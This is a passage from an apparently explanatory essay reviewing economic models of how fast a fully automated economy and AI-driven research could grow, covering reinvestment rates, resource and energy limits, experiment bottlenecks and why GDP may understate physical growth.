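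This method counts the capital in factories but leaves out mines, power stations and railways, which Binder's tables include. The two estimates also reach one year for partly different reasons, because Binder's main calculation includes no gain from better management. Their agreement is therefore weaker support for the one-year figure than it first seems.

The second method is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that a robot costs $100,000, works day and night, and is twice as productive per hour as the average manual worker. It would then do $240,000 of work a year and earn back its price in about five months. Binder's cheaper robot would do so in six weeks.

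A payback time is much shorter than a doubling time, because the price of a robot includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that built it. A manufacturer might spread that cost over ten years of production. If the number of robots doubles every year, new factories have to pay for themselves within about a year, so each robot's price has to cover roughly ten times as much of the factory's cost. Factories built in weeks would also cost far more than those built in a year or two. These corrections raise the estimated doubling time to between one and two years, and cheaper AI planning lowers it to about a year or less. Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this method.

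Production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has at times doubled about every two years. But those industries were small and could draw steel, power and workers from the rest of the economy, which an entire economy cannot do.

### What construction delays cost

Waiting for a factory to be built costs little in today's economy. At an interest rate of 5%, a two-year delay adds about 10% to the cost of the capital. In an economy growing at a continuous rate of 0.8 per year, capital put to use immediately would grow almost fivefold in those two years.

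Binder assumes an average delay of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Because builders add materials gradually, the average delay is about half the construction time, so a six-month delay corresponds to a year of construction. Most factories take one to two years to build.

In a later part of the series, Binder gives a simple formula for the effect of delays. If machines could reproduce at a rate r without delays, and each new machine takes L years to enter service, the growth rate g satisfies

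g = r × e^(−gL).

If r is 0.8, a delay of half a year lowers the growth rate to 0.59, and two years lowers it to 0.38. Growth falls below 30% a year only if the average delay exceeds about four years. Ordinary construction times therefore cannot by themselves prevent explosive growth, provided the economy reinvests everything.

Delays matter more when machines are more productive. If r doubles to 1.6 and the delay stays at half a year, the growth rate rises only from 0.59 to 0.98. More productive machines can't speed up growth much once the delay takes up most of the doubling time.

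Permits could add years to these delays. In the later estimates, Binder makes the technical assumption that construction crews match the fastest builders on record. Binder also assumes that AI removes all regulatory waiting time, which depends on governments.

### How much people would consume

How much output is reinvested rather than consumed affects growth more than most physical costs do. Binder estimates that people now consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Robots would make investment far more profitable because new factories would no longer need human workers.

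To estimate how much people would then save, Binder uses a standard formula named after the economist Frank Ramsey:

growth rate = (maximum self-reproduction rate − impatience) / η.

Impatience is the rate at which people discount future consumption simply because it comes later. η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value to people as they get richer. Without impatience, people would reinvest all net output if η were 1 and half of it if η were 2. In a survey of more than 200 economists, the average answer for η was 1.35, which implies reinvesting about three-quarters.

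The formula describes what a single planner should do for a whole society, but millions of owners, voters and governments might choose differently. The table shows the results at other saving rates. These come from a new, rough calculation that assumes the economy has one kind of machine, with 8% wearing out each year, and adjusts for delays to match Binder's results. Reinvested output includes output used to replace worn-out machines.

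| Share of output reinvested | Yearly growth, around the clock with maintenance stops | Yearly growth, every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 18% |
| 30% | 16% | 32% |
| 50% | 33% | 64% |
| 75% | 56% | 108% |
| 100% | 80% | 159% |

To grow explosively, the economy must reinvest almost half its output if plants stop for maintenance, but only about 28% if they never stop. Binder gives a doubling time of 20 months, or 52% growth a year, for an economy that reinvests half its output, which is between the growth rates in the two columns.

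Binder argues that anyone who forecasts slow growth is in effect forecasting that full automation will not happen. This is fair for forecasts of 2 or 3% a year, since a fully automated economy would grow much faster even at today's saving rate. But full automation would not guarantee growth of 30%. If people kept consuming four-fifths of output, the economy would grow by about 8 to 18% a year.

Competition might raise saving rates. In Binder's example, two countries start at the same size and could each grow at a rate of 0.8 per year if they reinvested everything. One does so, while the other reinvests half. After two years, the first country produces about twice as much as the second. A military rivalry would give both a strong reason to save. Demand for goods would not limit growth at first. Binder estimates that bringing everyone to the living standard of a wealthy American would take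 more than ten times today's physical output. If industry doubled every 14 months, it would reach ten times its present size in about four years, and further growth would then depend on new uses for its output.

### Getting there from today's economy

Today's economy makes far more consumer goods and services, and far fewer machines, than the fastest-growing mix. Binder first models the transition as if all goods were interchangeable. Suppose investors put a fraction f of today's output into a new automated sector every year, and that sector reinvests everything it makes. If the economy needs c dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output, the new sector becomes as large as the old economy after

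ln(1 + c × g / f) / g years.

About 13% of US output goes into buildings, equipment and housing. If all of that went into the automated sector, with g at 0.59 and c at 3, total output would double in about four and a half years. If investors put in only 0.1% of output, doubling would take almost 13 years. Cutting the investment by a factor of 130 adds only about eight years, because the automated sector soon grows mainly by reinvesting its own output.

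The more detailed version covers 71 industries and finds the fastest path that keeps consumption at or above today's level. Machinery makes up 1.1% of US output now and would make up 17% in the fastest-growing mix, while metals would rise from 0.6% to almost 7%. Both can double within months because they start small and the economy can direct a lot of new investment to them.

Electricity grows more slowly because almost everything already depends on it, leaving little spare supply to redirect. It also takes a lot of capital, about $7.60 for each dollar of yearly output from today's grid. Binder finds that electricity generation would double in about four years and double again in another two.

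The exact times depend on how much the economy reinvests and how long new capital takes to enter service. If the economy reinvests half its output and new capital takes half a year to enter service, energy output doubles in 4.3 years and again in another 2.3, so growth averages about 17% a year at first and then 35%. If it reinvests only 30%, the first doubling takes 5.3 years and the second 3.2, so growth averages about 14% and then 24%. Even after full automation, energy output would therefore take at least four years to reach explosive growth, and longer if the economy reinvested less.

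Dismantling houses, shops and offices for their materials would save only a few months, since people still use most of them and much of the material would be useless for factories.

Binder's model assumes full automation everywhere from the start and a planner who directs every investment. Real investors would take time to notice the opportunity and would make mistakes. But companies would probably build many robots and automated factories before the last tasks were automated, which would shorten the transition.

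### Copper and other ores

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* predicts that AI will greatly increase the pace of change but won't cause explosive growth, partly because resources are limited. Copper is probably the metal whose scarcity would matter most.

Miners have extracted about 800 million tonnes of copper, and nearly all of it is still in use. An economy with twice as many buildings and machines would therefore need about 800 million tonnes more. As miners use up the richer deposits, they dig up and crush more rock for each tonne of metal. Binder estimates how much more mining equipment each tonne would require in a larger economy.

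| Metal | Economy 2 times today's size | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron and aluminium | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium (a rare earth) | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

Mining is a small part of the economy, so even a large increase in the equipment it needs would have little effect on growth. If mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc took 20 times as much equipment, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.75.

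But this calculation treats scarcity as a higher cost and assumes the ore exists. An economy ten times as large, using copper as we do now, would need about 8 billion tonnes in total. Binder cites estimates of 5 to 6 billion tonnes for all copper resources, including undiscovered deposits. Below an ore grade of roughly 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate mineral grains, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

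Industry would therefore have to use less copper well before it reached ten times its present size. For most electrical uses it could switch to aluminium, which is far more abundant. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area of a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs only half as much. Motors with aluminium windings are about 30% larger than those with copper.

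Dysprosium may be harder to replace in robots. Their compact motors depend on strong magnets, and dysprosium keeps those magnets working at high temperatures. Ferrite magnets contain no rare earths but store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy for their size. Miners could get more dysprosium by extracting 50 to 100 times its weight in other rare earths and discarding what they could not sell, so a shortage would probably raise costs without stopping growth.

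### Oil and electricity

Oil is a harder limit. The world has used about 1,570 billion barrels and can recover roughly 1,500 billion more with current technology. Binder estimates that about a third of past consumption went into building today's capital stock. Doubling that stock by the same methods would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including fuel for transport and heating in the meantime. Expanding it to five times its current size would take at least 2,500 billion, more than the recoverable supply.

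Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size, and coal far longer, but burning so much of either would severely damage the climate. The alternative is to run industry on electricity from non-fossil sources. Binder calculated growth rates for plants that run around the clock except for maintenance, before accounting for delays and consumption.

| Energy supply | Maximum growth rate |
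|---|---|
| Today's fossil-based system | 0.79 |
| The same, with oil and gas five times as costly to extract | 0.58 |
| Nuclear power at projected 2030 costs | 0.50 |
| Solar with four-hour batteries at projected 2030 costs | 0.45 |

The combined rate of 0.59 includes a much smaller penalty for energy than full electrification would impose. Binder doubled mining and fossil fuel costs to represent poorer ores and a more expensive grid, which lowered the rate by only 0.09, while full electrification lowers it by about 0.3. With the same delays as before, an electrified economy would double in about 1.6 to 1.7 years if it reinvested everything. If it instead consumed the same share of its output as in Binder's consumption case, it would grow by roughly 22 to 25% a year, somewhat below the explosive threshold. These rough estimates assume that plants stop for maintenance, and growth would be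 faster if they never stopped.

Even these electricity figures may be optimistic. A reader objected that four hours of batteries are not nearly enough to make solar power reliable, and Binder agreed. Nuclear plants avoid that problem but currently take years to build, far longer than the delays in Binder's main calculation.

Energy sets a separate limit on growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion* defines the energy payback time as the time a power source needs to produce as much energy as it took to build. Current solar panels need about a year, according to a comment on the Forethought research note. An economy running only on these panels could not grow faster than 1 per year, even if it used all their output to make more panels. At a rate of 0.59, it would have to spend 59% of its energy on new panels. No law of physics requires a full year, according to the same comment. Duckweed, a small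 floating plant that runs on sunlight, can double in days. But this argument is about better technology, which Binder's calculation excludes.

### Computer chips

One reader of Binder's series thought that producing the most advanced chips might be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital every year. Chip factories are complex and slow to build, and money alone might not be enough to double their number that quickly. The reader added that chips might not limit the first doubling but could become the bottleneck by the fourth. Another reader pointed to the machines that print the finest circuits, which may be much harder to multiply than ordinary chip-making equipment.

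In a reply posted as djbinder, Binder argued that chips are only a small fraction of the capital an automated economy needs, even if they cost far more than expected. In the fastest-growing mix, data centres account for about 0.5% of output, so the economy could build extra chip factories to make up for long lead times. Binder added that a chip bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger industry in the tables and that the question needed more detailed study.

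Costs alone cannot establish how fast an automated industry could expand, because a cheap input can still hold up everything else if its suppliers cannot expand, as Kremer's O-ring example shows. Binder later added a separate construction delay for chip factories and the 90 days it now takes to process an advanced wafer. These additions account for the time a chip factory needs, but not for whether the few firms that make its most specialised tools could double their output every year. Industry could use older kinds of chips for many purposes, but would then need more electricity and equipment per robot.

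### Land and heat

Land and heat limit how large an automated economy can become, but not how fast it grows at first. People now use about 20 trillion watts of power. Covering a tenth of the world's land with 20%-efficient solar panels would supply roughly 25 times as much. If energy use doubled every 14 months, it would reach that level in about five and a half years.

Nuclear power needs much less land, but all the energy it produces ends up as heat. Sixty times today's energy use would equal about 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Supplying that much from nuclear plants would eventually warm the planet by about 2°C, on top of the warming from greenhouse gases. Solar panels add less heat, since the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway.

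In their note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar imagine using 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, about 500 times today's energy use. That much energy would run 100 trillion humanoid robots if each used as much power as a human body. Industry could reach that size after nine doublings, which would take ten and a half years at the same pace. Explosive growth could therefore last for several years before heat or a shortage of land stopped it, but probably not for several decades on Earth.

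### Whether production methods would stay the same

Input-output calculations assume that producing a dollar's worth of steel or machinery always takes the same inputs, however fast the economy grows. This assumption has worked well over short periods. In 1945, Wassily Leontief, the economist who developed input-output tables, projected how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and Binder reports that he was within a couple of percentage points. But the economy was growing by a few percent a year, so his success doesn't show that the assumption would hold during much faster growth.

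Firms in an automated economy would have good reasons to change their methods. For example, they could eliminate offices, payroll departments and other things that exist only for human workers, which Binder estimates would raise the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88. Both figures use a separate delay for each industry and leave out consumption and higher mining costs.

Cheaper, less durable equipment would also speed up expansion. A machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year, because the economy would be a billion times larger by the time the machine wears out. This gain is much less certain, because Binder took the limits on how far firms could cheapen each kind of equipment from estimates by the AI model Claude that weren't based on measurements.

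Returning to older production methods could also raise the growth rate. Since 1947, US companies have replaced workers with machines, so each dollar of output now takes more capital. By Binder's calculation, the maximum self-reproduction rate of the US economy has more than halved since then. With cheap robot labour, some methods that need many workers and little machinery would become attractive again. Combining all these changes, Binder estimates a rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. This estimate does not subtract consumption or include new estimates of resource depletion.

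Experience would lower costs further. Davidson and Hadshar use cost data from other industries to estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. They found no reliable cost data for robots.

Very fast growth could also make production less efficient. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that doubling the robot population in five months would require building factories in weeks, about 50 times faster than usual. Hurried construction costs more, and shortages of a few specialised parts could leave expensive equipment idle. The tables record average purchases in an economy with time to plan, so they contain almost no information about these costs. Binder's faster estimates are therefore more speculative than the yearly doubling, especially for the first few years, when robot builders would still be learning how to expand.

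## Whether experiments limit AI-driven research

Binder assumes fixed technology in the central estimates of how fast an automated industry could expand. Better technology would speed up that expansion, and AI might develop it, since much of research is thinking. Everyone can use a new idea at once, so a larger research effort can raise the productivity of a whole economy.

AI could multiply the number of researchers within a few years, but it would not do the same for laboratories, particle accelerators or patients willing to join a drug trial. It also would not shorten experiments that need years of observation. If research depends heavily on these things, even an enormous increase in researchers might speed it up only a little.

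Slow research would not by itself rule out explosive growth, because fully automated factories could double in a year or two with today's production methods. Erdil and Besiroglu think it very unlikely that unexpectedly hard research will block explosive growth, partly because the stock of digital workers can grow without new ideas. But full automation requires robots that have yet to be invented, and growth needs a steady supply of new technology to keep accelerating afterwards.

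### What instant thinking would save

Suppose a research project takes two years, one spent thinking and one spent waiting for experiments. AI that thinks instantly would finish it in one year, twice as fast. If a second project spent only a tenth of its time waiting for experiments, the same AI would finish it ten times as fast. AI that thinks only ten times as fast as people would still speed up the first project 1.8 times and the second 5.3 times.

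This example assumes that thinking and experiments happen one after the other and that the project always needs the same experiments. In practice, researchers often think while an experiment is running. If the experiment takes longer than the thinking, faster thinking saves no time. But better thinking could make some experiments unnecessary, and the gain would then be larger than in the example.

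The elasticity of substitution (σ) between thinking and experiments covers all these cases. If e is the share of the work that experiments account for at the start, unlimited thinking speeds up research by

gain = (1 / e)^(σ / (1 − σ)).

This is the weak-link formula for production, with experiments as the scarce task. σ is 0.5 if researchers alternate between thinking and running experiments, and 0 if they think while the experiment runs.

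| σ between thinking and experiments | Speed-up if experiments are half the work | Speed-up if experiments are a tenth of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 1,000 |

### A model of research as a set of tasks

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the same reasoning to whole fields of research. (This is the Northwestern economist who reviewed Davidson's report, not the Jones of Jones and Tonetti.) In the model, research consists of many tasks, such as framing a question, writing code or running a mass spectrometer. People could do all of them, but machines, which include microscopes and accelerators as well as AI, do some more cheaply. A laboratory divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make the fastest possible progress.

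Suppose AI makes some of the tasks practically free, and the laboratory used to spend a share u of its budget on all the others. Progress then speeds up by

gain = (1 / u)^(1 / (1 − σ)).

The exponent is larger than in the previous formula because the laboratory can move its money to the remaining tasks, just as displaced workers could move in the production model. If u is two-thirds and σ is 0.5, progress speeds up by a factor of 2.25, compared with 1.5 if the money could not be moved.

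Benjamin Jones takes the budget shares from US and OECD statistics, in which about two-thirds of research spending goes to labour and the rest to machines, materials and buildings. He bases σ on a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of fields of science and technology. The median field had a σ of about 0.5, and σ appeared to be below 1 in every field. But the study measured how results vary with the people on a team, so it is only indirect evidence about machines. Jones adds that computers have sped up calculations in economics far more than they have sped up economics itself.

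The table uses his budget shares and a σ of 0.5. The speed-ups of 4 and 36 are new calculations from the same formula.

| What AI makes practically free | Share of today's budget spent on everything else | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the non-labour tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 |
| All non-labour tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 |
| Half of the non-labour tasks and half of the human tasks | 1/2 | 4 |
| Half of the non-labour tasks and all human tasks | 1/6 | 36 |
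| All non-labour tasks and 90% of the human tasks | 1/15 | 225 |

The 36-fold case is the most relevant to the dispute over experiments. In it, AI and robots do all the work that people do now, but half of today's spending on equipment, materials and buildings remains necessary. Much of the gain comes from the laboratory being able to spend six times as much on these things.

Extra spending cannot always speed up research, however. A laboratory that buys a second microscope must still wait a year for a year-long experiment to finish. If extra spending did not speed up the remaining tasks at all, each speed-up in the table would shrink to its square root, so 36 would become 6 and 4 would become 2. The model therefore probably overstates the gains in fields where researchers spend most of their time waiting for results.

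Benjamin Jones calls AI transformative if it makes progress ten times as fast, an acceleration comparable to the Industrial Revolution. By his calculation, AI would have to take over about half of all human research tasks to do this, no matter how intelligent it was. If it took over 60%, machines would have to become about 100 times as productive at their tasks, and if it took over 80%, about ten times as productive.

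He applies this to the prediction by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that AI will provide a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". If more than half of human research tasks cannot be done on a computer, even millions of geniuses would not speed up research tenfold.

Much smaller gains would still matter over a long period. The 1.44-fold speed-up would raise productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year. Over 150 years, living standards would rise almost 50-fold instead of 15-fold.

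### Why a single speed-up fades

Making research ten times faster would not permanently raise growth tenfold, because ideas get harder to find. Returns to research are about one third for the US economy as a whole, so total factor productivity grows by 1% a year when research effort grows by 3% a year.

If AI suddenly made research ten times as fast and research effort kept growing by 3% a year, TFP growth would, by a simple calculation, jump to 10% a year, then fall to about 4.4% after five years and 3% after ten. TFP would rise by 65% over the decade, compared with 10% without the speedup. In the long run, TFP growth would return to 1% a year, with TFP a little more than twice as high as it would have been without the speedup.

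Lasting acceleration therefore requires feedback from better technology to more research. Returns to research differ greatly between fields and are highest in the fields that produce AI. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) measures these returns by how many times a technology doubles when the total research put into it doubles. If that number is above 1 and the technology itself supplies the researchers, each doubling comes sooner than the last.

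For AI software, Forethought gives a central estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Estimates for particular kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logical problems, with image recognition at 1.4. For computer chips, recent history suggests about 5, but Forethought expects this figure to fall as chips approach physical limits. Leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles, Forethought thinks there is about a 50% chance that better software alone could sustain accelerating AI progress.

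### Feedback among research sectors

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine several of these fields in one model. Better software and chips let the economy run more AI researchers, who improve software and chips further. Higher output also pays for more chips and more research. Growth accelerates if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In the paper, any accelerating growth counts as explosive, even while it is below 30% a year.

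A rough version of this condition, not the paper's own equation, shows how the loops add up. Suppose AI does a share f of the human tasks in every sector, σ between tasks is 1, and the number of AI workers doubles. Research effort then rises by f doublings. With returns of 1.2 for software and 5 for chips, software improves by 1.2 × f doublings and chips by 5 × f.

Output rises by about 1.5 × f doublings. Of this, 1 × f comes from the additional labour and the machines that the economy buys to go with it, and roughly 0.5 × f from research that raises productivity elsewhere. The economy can then afford correspondingly more chips. In total, the first doubling of AI workers leads to a further

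f × (1.2 + 5 + 1.5) = 7.7 × f doublings.

Growth accelerates if this is more than 1, which requires an f of at least 13%. Davidson and colleagues give the same threshold in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about their paper. They add that automating 8% of tasks would double the economy's long-run growth rate. In the rough version, automating chip research matters most because its returns are by far the largest number in the sum.

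In Davidson and colleagues' best-known simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. In the rough version, software contributes 1.2 and the other loops contribute 0.05 × 6.5, or about 0.3, for a total of 1.5. If the returns to software research were below about 0.7, the total would be less than 1 and growth would not accelerate. Forethought cites a plausible range of 0.5 to 2 after allowing for limited computing power, so the evidence does not rule out returns that low. Davidson and colleagues also warn that the explosion could take many decades if the total is only slightly above 1.

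Davidson and colleagues' results differ from Benjamin Jones's mainly because they set σ between tasks at 1, while he sets it at 0.5. In their model, a scarce task therefore never caps total output. Suppose AI does 5% of the work in a sector, and the number of AI workers rises a millionfold. If σ is 1, the sector's output doubles, and more AI workers would raise it further. If σ is 0.5, output rises by at most 5%, or 11% if people and money move to the remaining tasks.

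Davidson and colleagues acknowledge in their column that the six-year simulation leaves out bottlenecks, which they consider an important part of the economics of AI. They also show that growth can accelerate despite bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Benjamin Jones similarly concludes that the share of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. The six-year figure shows how strong the feedback could be without bottlenecks, but it is little help in predicting how soon AI could take over laboratory work.

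Even fully automated software research needs computing power to test new ideas, so computing power can be a bottleneck just as laboratories can. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates σ between computing power and research labour using two models, which give opposite results. In the baseline model, the two are strong substitutes, so better thinking could make up for scarce computing power. In the second, which accounts for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced AI, σ is close to 0, so more thinking alone would achieve almost nothing. The data are too limited to settle which model is right. But the supply of chips, unlike time, can grow quickly. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, more than tripling each year. Even at a σ of 0, research could speed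 up as long as the computing power needed for experiments grew more slowly than the supply of chips.

### Whether AI could get around experiments

In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu, who wrote the review with Erdil, debated how much time experiments would take. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century for at least a decade, which is about 20% a year for income per person. If AI could do most or all human tasks, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65% and Clancy put it at 10 to 20%.

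Clancy argued that researchers have to test their ideas against reality, and many tests involve waiting. Diseases take time to progress, social programmes take time to have an effect, and engineers have to build a rocket before they can launch it. He expected many small obstacles to add up, though he did not think any one delay would prevent explosive growth.

Besiroglu asked what would happen if AI put a thousand times as much thinking into research. He suggested running many experiments at once, designing each one to be more informative, and replacing some with predictions or simulations. Clancy replied that nobody knew whether these methods would work well enough. Neither gave measurements of how much time the methods would save. They probably help some kinds of research much more than others.

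Running experiments at the same time clearly speeds up simple searches. Suppose an engineer wants the best of 1,024 temperature settings, and each test shows only whether the best setting is higher or lower. Testing one setting at a time takes ten rounds, because each test halves the possibilities. Running 31 tests at once takes only two rounds and 62 tests in total, and running 1,023 at once takes one round. A fivefold gain in speed takes about six times as many tests, and a tenfold gain about a hundred times as many. A rich automated economy might be willing to run the extra tests, as Besiroglu suggested, but the search would still take at least as long as one round.

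Most research problems have far too many possibilities to test them all. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) considers an AI model with ten trillion parameters. Nobody could test every version of it, because just storing them all would take a structure far larger than the observable universe. Researchers therefore have to use the results of one round of experiments to decide what to try in the next.

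Trammell argues that standard growth models leave out the limit that experiments place on research, because in those models, enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed. He gives the counterexample of a robot factory, where no number of engineers could double productivity in ten minutes because they would need several rounds of changes and tests.

He therefore adds to the model a measure of how well technology lets researchers divide up their work and combine the results. If this improves as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual predictions hold. If it improves more slowly, the acceleration takes longer. If it improves only fast enough for steady growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

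Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but he thinks past returns to research cannot be used to predict when. Those returns come from a period when researchers were scarce, so they are a poor guide to what happens when millions of AI researchers work on the same problem. AI researchers can share code and results instantly and should be much easier to coordinate than people, but they may also think too much alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

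Choosing better experiments may therefore depend more on how good the researchers are than on how many there are. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises models in which enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. A million weaker researchers might need ten rounds of experiments to reach a result that a more capable AI could reach in five. Research would then go twice as fast with the more capable AI, even if each experiment took just as long.

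Simulation works best where scientists already know the underlying laws. Besiroglu's examples are cars, rockets and computer chips, whose behaviour follows from well-understood physics. Simulating a human body is much harder, because scientists don't know all the ways a new drug could affect it. They would need experiments to build the simulation, and more to check whether they could trust it.

Automated laboratories would eliminate the time that experiments spend waiting for people. A laboratory that now operates 40 hours a week could run for all 168 and start about four times as many experiments if machines are the limiting factor. This would require robots that can handle delicate samples, unless engineers redesigned the work around simpler machines. Automation would not shorten steps such as growing bacteria overnight.

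### Drug trials and mathematics

Drug development shows how much waiting would remain. Suppose, using illustrative round numbers, that a new drug takes two years to design, two years to test in cells and animals, and six years to test in people. Of those six years, two are spent getting permits and finding patients, and four are spent observing the patients.

If AI designed the drug instantly, the total would fall from ten years to eight. If an automated laboratory also halved the time for cell and animal tests, and the trials could start immediately, the total would fall to five years, four of them spent watching patients. Some of that wait is unavoidable, because testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks over three years requires patients to take it for three years.

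Better predictions could increase the number of successful drugs much more than they shorten each trial. Suppose one in ten drugs that enter trials now succeeds, and AI raises this to one in two. Trials with the same number of patients would then produce five times as many successful drugs. The first of these would arrive no sooner, but after that, successful drugs would arrive at five times the old rate.

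Long trials therefore do not necessarily mean slow progress. They slow it most when each discovery depends on the result of the previous trial, because those trials cannot run at the same time. The supply of patients also limits the number of trials, especially for rare diseases. As Clancy points out, US regulators require trials before they approve a drug, so even an excellent prediction would save time only if regulators accepted it as evidence.

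Pure mathematics has none of these delays. Proving a theorem doesn't require patients, and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. Benjamin Jones writes that superintelligent AI could speed up progress enormously in fields like mathematics and software design, where thinking is nearly all of the work. With a σ of 0.5, his formula gives a maximum speed-up of 10,000-fold if everything other than thinking accounts for 1% of the budget, and fourfold if it accounts for half, as it might in an experimental science.

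The early evidence fits this contrast. In 2025, Benjamin Jones reported that the best AI models already answered very difficult questions on a standard mathematics test with high accuracy. His example from laboratory science is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It made one important step in drug design radically faster, but he judges that this alone does not speed up the whole process very much. Researchers still have to find a compound that acts on the protein without serious side effects, then test it in cells, animals and people.

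AlphaFold is only an illustration, though, and its effect on the number of new drugs would be difficult to measure so soon. The system's main results appeared in 2021, so on the ten-year schedule above, the first drugs designed with its help would not reach patients until 2031. The lack of a visible gain by 2026 shows that trials are slow, but not that the eventual gain will be small.

Uneven progress between fields would also limit AI's effect on the whole economy. Benjamin Jones calls this a double bottleneck, because slow tasks hold back each field of research and slow fields hold back total output. Suppose AI raises productivity growth from 1% to 10% a year in half of the economy and leaves it at 1% in the other half, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 between the two. Total growth from these gains starts at 5.5% a year. As the fast half's output becomes cheaper, its share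 of spending shrinks. After 20 years, total growth is 2.3% a year if workers and machines stay where they are, or 3.6% if they move freely to the slow half.

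## Why rapid physical growth may not show in GDP

An economy could double its output of machines every year while its measured GDP grew by only 2 or 3%. Statisticians weight each good's growth by its share of spending, and that share can collapse as the good becomes plentiful. Some of the dispute over explosive growth arises because the two sides do not always measure the same thing. Most economists forecast GDP, while Binder counts physical output and declines to convert it to GDP because an industrial explosion would drastically change the prices that any conversion relies on.

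Binder's growth rates do not depend on the weights, because every industry grows at the same pace at the maximum self-reproduction rate. The weights matter when some of what people buy, such as care from a human nurse, grows much more slowly than the rest.

### How GDP weights each good

Real GDP growth is the average growth in the quantities of all goods, with each good weighted by its share of spending (Trammell 2026, *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*). If a good takes 20% of spending and its quantity rises by 1%, it adds 0.2 percentage points to GDP growth. Statisticians keep updating the shares, a method called chain-weighting.

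Suppose machines take 10% of spending and their output doubles every year, while human services take 90% and grow by 1%. In the first year, GDP grows by

0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 1% = 10.9%.

What happens next depends on σ, which here measures how readily buyers switch between machines and services. If σ is 0.5, buyers have limited use for extra machines. To sell twice as many, producers have to cut the price by about three-quarters relative to services, so spending on machines falls by about half relative to spending on services. In general, the ratio of the two spending shares changes in proportion to

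(machine output / service output)^((σ − 1)/σ).

Jones and Tonetti use the same exponent for the income shares of labour and capital. At σ = 0.5 it equals −1, which gives these results:

| Year | Machine output at year's end (start = 1) | Machines' share of spending at year's start | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10.0% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 4 | 5.3% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 8 | 2.8% | 3.7% |
| 4 | 16 | 1.4% | 2.4% |

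The table uses the shares at the start of each year. US statisticians combine the results from opening and closing prices, which would give GDP growth of 7.3% in the first year and 1.9% in the fourth. If σ were 1, the machines' share would stay at 10% and GDP would grow by 10.9% every year. If σ were 2, the share would rise, and GDP growth would pass 30% in the fifth year.

Valuing everything at first-year prices would raise measured GDP growth in the fourth year from 2.4% to 47%, for the same machines and services. But fixed prices produce absurd results over long periods. In 1949 a transistor cost about $1,000, and manufacturers now make almost 10^21 a year. At the 1949 price, one year's output would be worth about a trillion trillion dollars.

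### Baumol's cost disease and the case of computers

Economists call this shift in spending Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. Performing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did two centuries ago. But rising productivity elsewhere raises wages throughout the economy, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people keep going to concerts anyway, concerts take up a growing share of spending, and total growth slows towards the pace of the slowest industries.

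*When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) gives an example of how far GDP can diverge from welfare. An economy produces only food, and its productivity grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, for which productivity grows by 1% a year. People are better off, because they can now enjoy music as well as food. Yet GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1%, and GDP eventually becomes much lower than it would have been without the quartet.

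Baumol's cost disease has been mild so far. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity*, compared prices and spending for 89 categories of US consumption from 1929 to 2012. The share of spending on the categories with the fastest price declines fell slightly, which slowed total consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. The effect could be much larger in an industrial explosion, because the gap between the fastest and slowest industries would be far wider.

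Computers are the closest thing to a historical precedent. Jones (2025) reports in the talk *AI and Economic Growth* that computers' share of US GDP rose from about 2.5% to 3.1% in the 1990s, then fell to about 2%. In a newer series that Jones presented in May 2026, information technology's share of US value added stays between roughly 3% and 4.5% from 1985 to 2025. Computing power grew enormously over those decades, but its price fell so fast that spending on it hardly rose relative to the economy.

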